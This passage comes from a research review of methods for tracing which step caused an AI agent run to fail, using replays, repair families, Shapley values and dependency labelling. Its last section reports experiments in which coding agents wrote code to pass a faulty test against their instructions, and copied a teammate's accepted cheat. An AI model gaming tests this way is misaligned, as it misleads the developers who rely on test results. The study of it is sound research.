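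In the museum run, this is step 4, where a new choice succeeds 5% of the time. With only 20 replays per step, there is a 36% chance that every replay at step 4 fails, and the rule would then select step 3. The rule also identifies the last chance to save the run, which may come long after the first mistake. Shah validated the method only on small simulated processes whose causes were known in advance. In the first, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the method identified that step.

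*ReplayRCA* uses the other control, repeating the original action, to compare how well models diagnose failures. Its 62 failed runs come from agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. The dataset includes a failure only if it recurred in at least two of three attempts at the task and the agent rarely avoided it when replayed from just before its first irreversible action. The diagnosing model reads the whole run, then names one step and one replacement tool call. The agent continues five times from the replacement and five times from its original action at that step. The diagnosis's score is the difference between the two success rates.

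The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, rescued 55.8% of continuations, 51.3 percentage points more than the control. The lowest-scoring model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 32.3 points, or 47.4 when the researchers let it reason for longer. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is tentative.

The researchers also tested a useless method, which picks a random step and repeats the agent's own action there. It succeeded 27.7% of the time, so without the control it would seem to repair more than a quarter of the failures. After subtracting the control, its score was −0.6.

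In one run of 44 steps, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Nine models replaced the email at step 43. For seven of them, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the control. Two other models instead looked up an order at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none for the control. Another model changed a refund at step 42, which led to no successes, compared with three for the control.

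Five continuations per run are enough for averaging over 62 runs, but they give weaker evidence about any single run. With five continuations of each kind, Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.024 for five successes against one, and 0.083 for three against none. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 55% and 25% in the museum run would take about 40 continuations of each kind.

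Repeating the original action doesn't answer every objection. A developer may need other comparisons as well:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The original action at the same step | The agent would have recovered anyway |
| A new choice by the agent at the same step | Trying again would have worked as well |
| The same advice at a different step | The advice helps wherever it is given |
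| An unedited replay against the original system continuing live | Restoring the run changed its behaviour |

The last comparison matters because a fault in the restoring process can affect both the corrected replays and their control. This happened in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment with randomly failing tools, where the final outcomes were the same in every case, so checking outcomes alone would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history should report replay evidence and measure how well the restored state matches the live one.

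Such evidence is still uncommon. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model reviewers classify 41 papers on agent failures. One reviewer found a single paper that restored a working state mid-run and continued the same agent, and the other found three. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe one system, REFLECT, that includes both a placebo and a correction at the wrong step.

They also point out that correcting only the messages an agent sees doesn't undo changes its mistake made to the environment. If the agent issued a wrong refund, for example, the refund stays in place and the agent continues with a history that doesn't match the accounts. To test the whole effect of the mistake, the replay has to begin before the refund.

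### A repairable step may not be a mistake

Even with a good control, a rescue shows only that changing a step could repair the run, which doesn't prove the step was wrong. *ReplayRCA* gives the example of an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund can repair the run. Both corrections count in the score because the benchmark measures useful corrections, not original causes.

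In an extreme case, replacing the writer's answer at step 6 of the museum run with "2,000 people a day" always makes the run succeed, although the writer only passed on the number it had received. A method with access to the correct answer could make almost any question-answering run succeed this way.

*CausalFlow* leaves out the last step, but a correction to an earlier step could still supply the answer. This may be one reason so many steps in its mathematics runs looked responsible. In an experiment that tried five corrections for each of 825 steps from 100 failed runs, at least two corrections worked for 615 of the steps. That is about six steps per run, although *CausalFlow* describes most repaired runs as having only one or two responsible steps.

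*ReplayRCA* makes this shortcut harder by allowing only one tool call and removing or shortening free text, so that the diagnoser can't send instructions to the agent. When the researchers forced GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step of every run, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1.

A run can also succeed despite a wrong step. Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, replays a run to a chosen point and continues it in three ways: unchanged, with one of the team's rules broken, and with the rule restored. In one task, a team of agents weighs reports that support different conclusions, and two of the reports are copies of the same news story. The rule is to count such copies once. Han broke either this rule or a related one, which requires the team to verify reports, in 72 runs. The team still reached the right answer in 43 of them. In one of those 43, the agent combining the reports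 noticed the copies and corrected the count.

Unlike a rescue, breaking a step on purpose tests whether the fault alone is enough to cause the failure. It isn't enough if the team still succeeds.

A suspected step may still be a cause even if correcting it doesn't rescue the run. The correction may have been poor, or the agent may have been unable to carry it out. *ReplayRCA* reports five failures that none of the 13 models repaired, and suggests that some failures combine several independent mistakes, in which case correcting one wouldn't be enough.

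### Both repairs, or either one

If the museum planner divides every total by 52, a developer has to correct both the search and the division to fix the run. If the planner normally divides correctly, correcting either the search at step 2 or the report at step 4 is enough. The table compares the two cases, assuming nothing else goes wrong.

| Steps corrected | Search and division, with a planner that always divides by 52 | Search and report, with a planner that divides correctly |
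|---|---|---|
| Neither | Fails | Fails |
| Only the search | Fails | Succeeds |
| Only the other step | Fails | Succeeds |
| Both | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Smallest repairs | One pair: search and division | Two single repairs: search, or report |

A ranking of steps can't show this difference. It can put the same two steps at the top in both situations, so a developer wouldn't know whether to correct both or choose one. Testing one step at a time finds both alternatives in the second situation but finds nothing in the first, as if neither step mattered.

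*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* therefore looks for every set of corrections that makes the run succeed and contains no smaller set that would also work. It calls this collection a *minimal repair family*. Delta debugging, by contrast, stops once it finds one 1-minimal set.

Testing every combination quickly becomes expensive. A run of 50 steps has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. With ten replays each, the pairs alone would need 12,250 replays. The method limits itself to single steps and pairs, and uses a graph of which messages depend on which others:

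1. It discards messages that cannot have influenced the failure.
2. It replaces each remaining message with a correct version and replays what follows.
3. It then tests pairs, skipping any pair that contains a message whose correction was enough on its own.

The two messages in a pair must also come from different agents, neither may depend on the other, and both must affect the same later step. These restrictions avoid many replays, but they would exclude the museum's search and division, because the division uses the number the search returned.

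The researchers tested the method on 90 simulated four-agent workflows. A third had a single fault, a third had two faulty messages that both needed repair, and a third had alternative repairs that were each enough alone. The method found the exact family of repairs in all 90 cases with an average of 25.3 replays, 55.1% fewer than the 56.3 needed to test every message and pair. Testing only single messages found the exact family in two thirds of the cases and missed all the joint repairs. The method returned no answer on 30 further workflows in which one faulty message depended on the other.

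The researchers also ran a pilot with 24 arithmetic tasks and a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They corrupted messages from one or both of two solving agents, and an aggregator combined the results. The method again found every family, with ten model calls per case instead of 21. A judge that read the log without replaying anything found the right family in a third of the cases and missed all the joint repairs.

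In both tests, the method received the correct replacement messages in advance, so the tests measured the search separately from writing corrections. A developer with a real failure would have to write the corrections, and a bad one could hide a repair that would otherwise work. Each pilot case also had only three messages to consider, one of them irrelevant.

The method also needs a nearly complete record of dependencies. When the researchers hid a random 10% of the links in the simulated workflows, the share of families the method recovered exactly fell from 1.000 to 0.552. A missing link can make the method discard a message that matters or overlook the point where two mistakes meet. Recording every relevant link would be difficult in real agent runs, where a later reply may use any part of a long history.

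### Sharing responsibility

If two steps cause a failure together, a developer may want to divide the responsibility between them. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this by adding the steps one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much each one contributes.

When the search and the division must both be repaired, the first repair contributes nothing and the second restores success. Each step comes first in half of the orders, so each receives a share of ½. When repairing either the search or the report is enough, the first repair restores success and the second adds nothing, so each step again receives ½. The shares are fair in both situations, but because they are identical, a developer can't tell from them how many repairs to make.

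In the experiments in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, choosing the two steps with the largest Shapley values always produced a successful repair, but it recovered the exact repair family in only a third of the cases. It named two steps even when one was enough. Computing the values exactly took an average of 3,285 replays, compared with 25.3 for the family search.

Shapley values are more useful for avoiding double counting. Shah simulated a process that failed only if two steps both went wrong. The reported totals imply that each step went wrong 30% of the time when resampled. Resampling the first step also resamples the second, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 9%, or 91 percentage points. Resampling only the second reduces it to 30%, or 70 points. These effects add up to 161 points, but changing both steps can reduce the failure rate by at most 91. The Shapley value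 gives each step half of the 91 points. Shah's estimates, from randomly sampled orders, were 44 and 45 points, with almost nothing for an irrelevant third step.

Dividing responsibility by the drops in prefix value would give 23% to the first step and 77% to the second, because the second lowers the chance of success more. Shapley shares ignore the order of the steps, so they are a reasonable way to divide responsibility for a joint mistake, but they don't identify the best moment to intervene.

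### Following an error through its dependencies

Rafi and colleagues also use dependencies to narrow the search, but without replaying the run. Their system, FALAT, first uses a language model to describe what a sound run should have looked like, given the task, the agents' roles and the wrong final answer. FALAT withholds the intermediate steps at this stage, so the agents' mistaken reasoning can't influence the description. It then summarises the run at three levels of detail and marks suspicious steps.

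Next, the model labels the links between these steps. A step can follow from an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, have nothing to do with it, introduce a new error or lead nowhere. In the museum run, reporting 1,095,000 at step 4 follows from the subagent's earlier choice of that number, while dividing by 52 introduces a new error. FALAT can then discard steps that only pass on an earlier error or whose errors the agents later corrected.

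FALAT uses a language model to judge whether correcting each of up to three remaining candidate steps would recover the right answer, and then to compare the best candidate with its neighbours. Because all of these judgements come from the model, FALAT may credit a correction that would not work in an actual replay.

FALAT found the labelled step in 46.0% of the short Who&When logs and 29.1% of the long Magentic-One logs, using the best of three models for each set. Without labels on the links, accuracy with GPT-5.4-Mini fell from 42.0% to 37.3% on the short logs and from 22.2% to 18.8% on the Magentic-One logs.

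Rafi and colleagues allow a failure to have several responsible steps, but in their experiments FALAT selects only one. They acknowledge that FALAT may do worse when several errors interact, or when related steps are far apart in the log. If the museum planner always divided by 52, no single candidate would restore the right answer.

### The first cheat and its copies

A mistake can also spread because other agents see it and do the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote programs that had to pass several tests, one of which rejected correct code. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the problem.

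Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of one another's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Vaid found that most of the difference came from telling teams, in one sentence of their instructions, that any code that passed the tests they could see would be accepted. Cheating rose to 30 of 68 among agents working alone when they were given that sentence, and fell to 4 of 68 among agents in teams when it was removed.

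Once the cheating had started, the shared record became a second cause of it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Other differences between the agents' surroundings could partly explain the network figures, but the experiments that changed only the record show that seeing a cheat makes cheating more likely.

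Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The effect depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Each cheating agent in the first experiment wrote its own code, so a method that looks for recurring actions would have to group the copies by what they did. It would then find them easily. But every team's instructions contain the sentence that prompted the first cheats, so comparing those runs can't single it out. The museum team's plan had the same problem. The developer would need runs with and without the sentence, and an outcome check that isn't based on the faulty test. A check based on that test would label the cheating runs successful and the honest ones failed.

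Replacing the first cheat and replaying the run could also mislead a developer. If each agent in a team of four independently has a 33% chance of cheating in the first round, replacing one agent's cheat with honest work still leaves a 70% chance that at least one of the other three cheats. Removing the sentence reduces each agent's chance of cheating to about 6%, and the chance that at least one of the four cheats to about 22%.

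Stopping cheating from spreading requires a different change from preventing the first cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though it was nearly always labelled as rejected. In the 256-agent networks, warnings from honest agents about the faulty test kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent.
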